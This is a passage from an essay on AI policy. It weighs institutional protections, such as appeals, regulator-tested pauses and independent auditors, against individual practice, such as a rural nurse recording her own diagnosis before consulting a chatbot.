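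The case for putting institutions first is strongest for people subject to automated decisions, because they can't grant themselves an appeal. It is weaker for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, because there is no decision for a court or regulator to review. Even then, institutions could require designs that companies have little reason to adopt on their own, such as a 30-second pause before high-stakes advice. Forced pauses are unpopular and their benefits are uncertain, so a regulator should test them before requiring them.

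Institutions meant to protect people's abilities also depend on people who have those abilities. A regulator needs auditors who can find an error without asking the system they are auditing, and a court needs judges who do more than read an AI summary of the case. Training and unaided practice are therefore still needed if institutions come first, and the main change is who has to arrange and pay for them.

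Barrio points out that many countries lack strong institutions, and that people there will often adopt AI because nothing else is available on the scale they need. A rural clinic with one nurse and a chatbot can't wait for its government to set up a regulator. The nurse can still write down her own diagnosis before asking for the chatbot's, and call a doctor in the nearest town if the two disagree.
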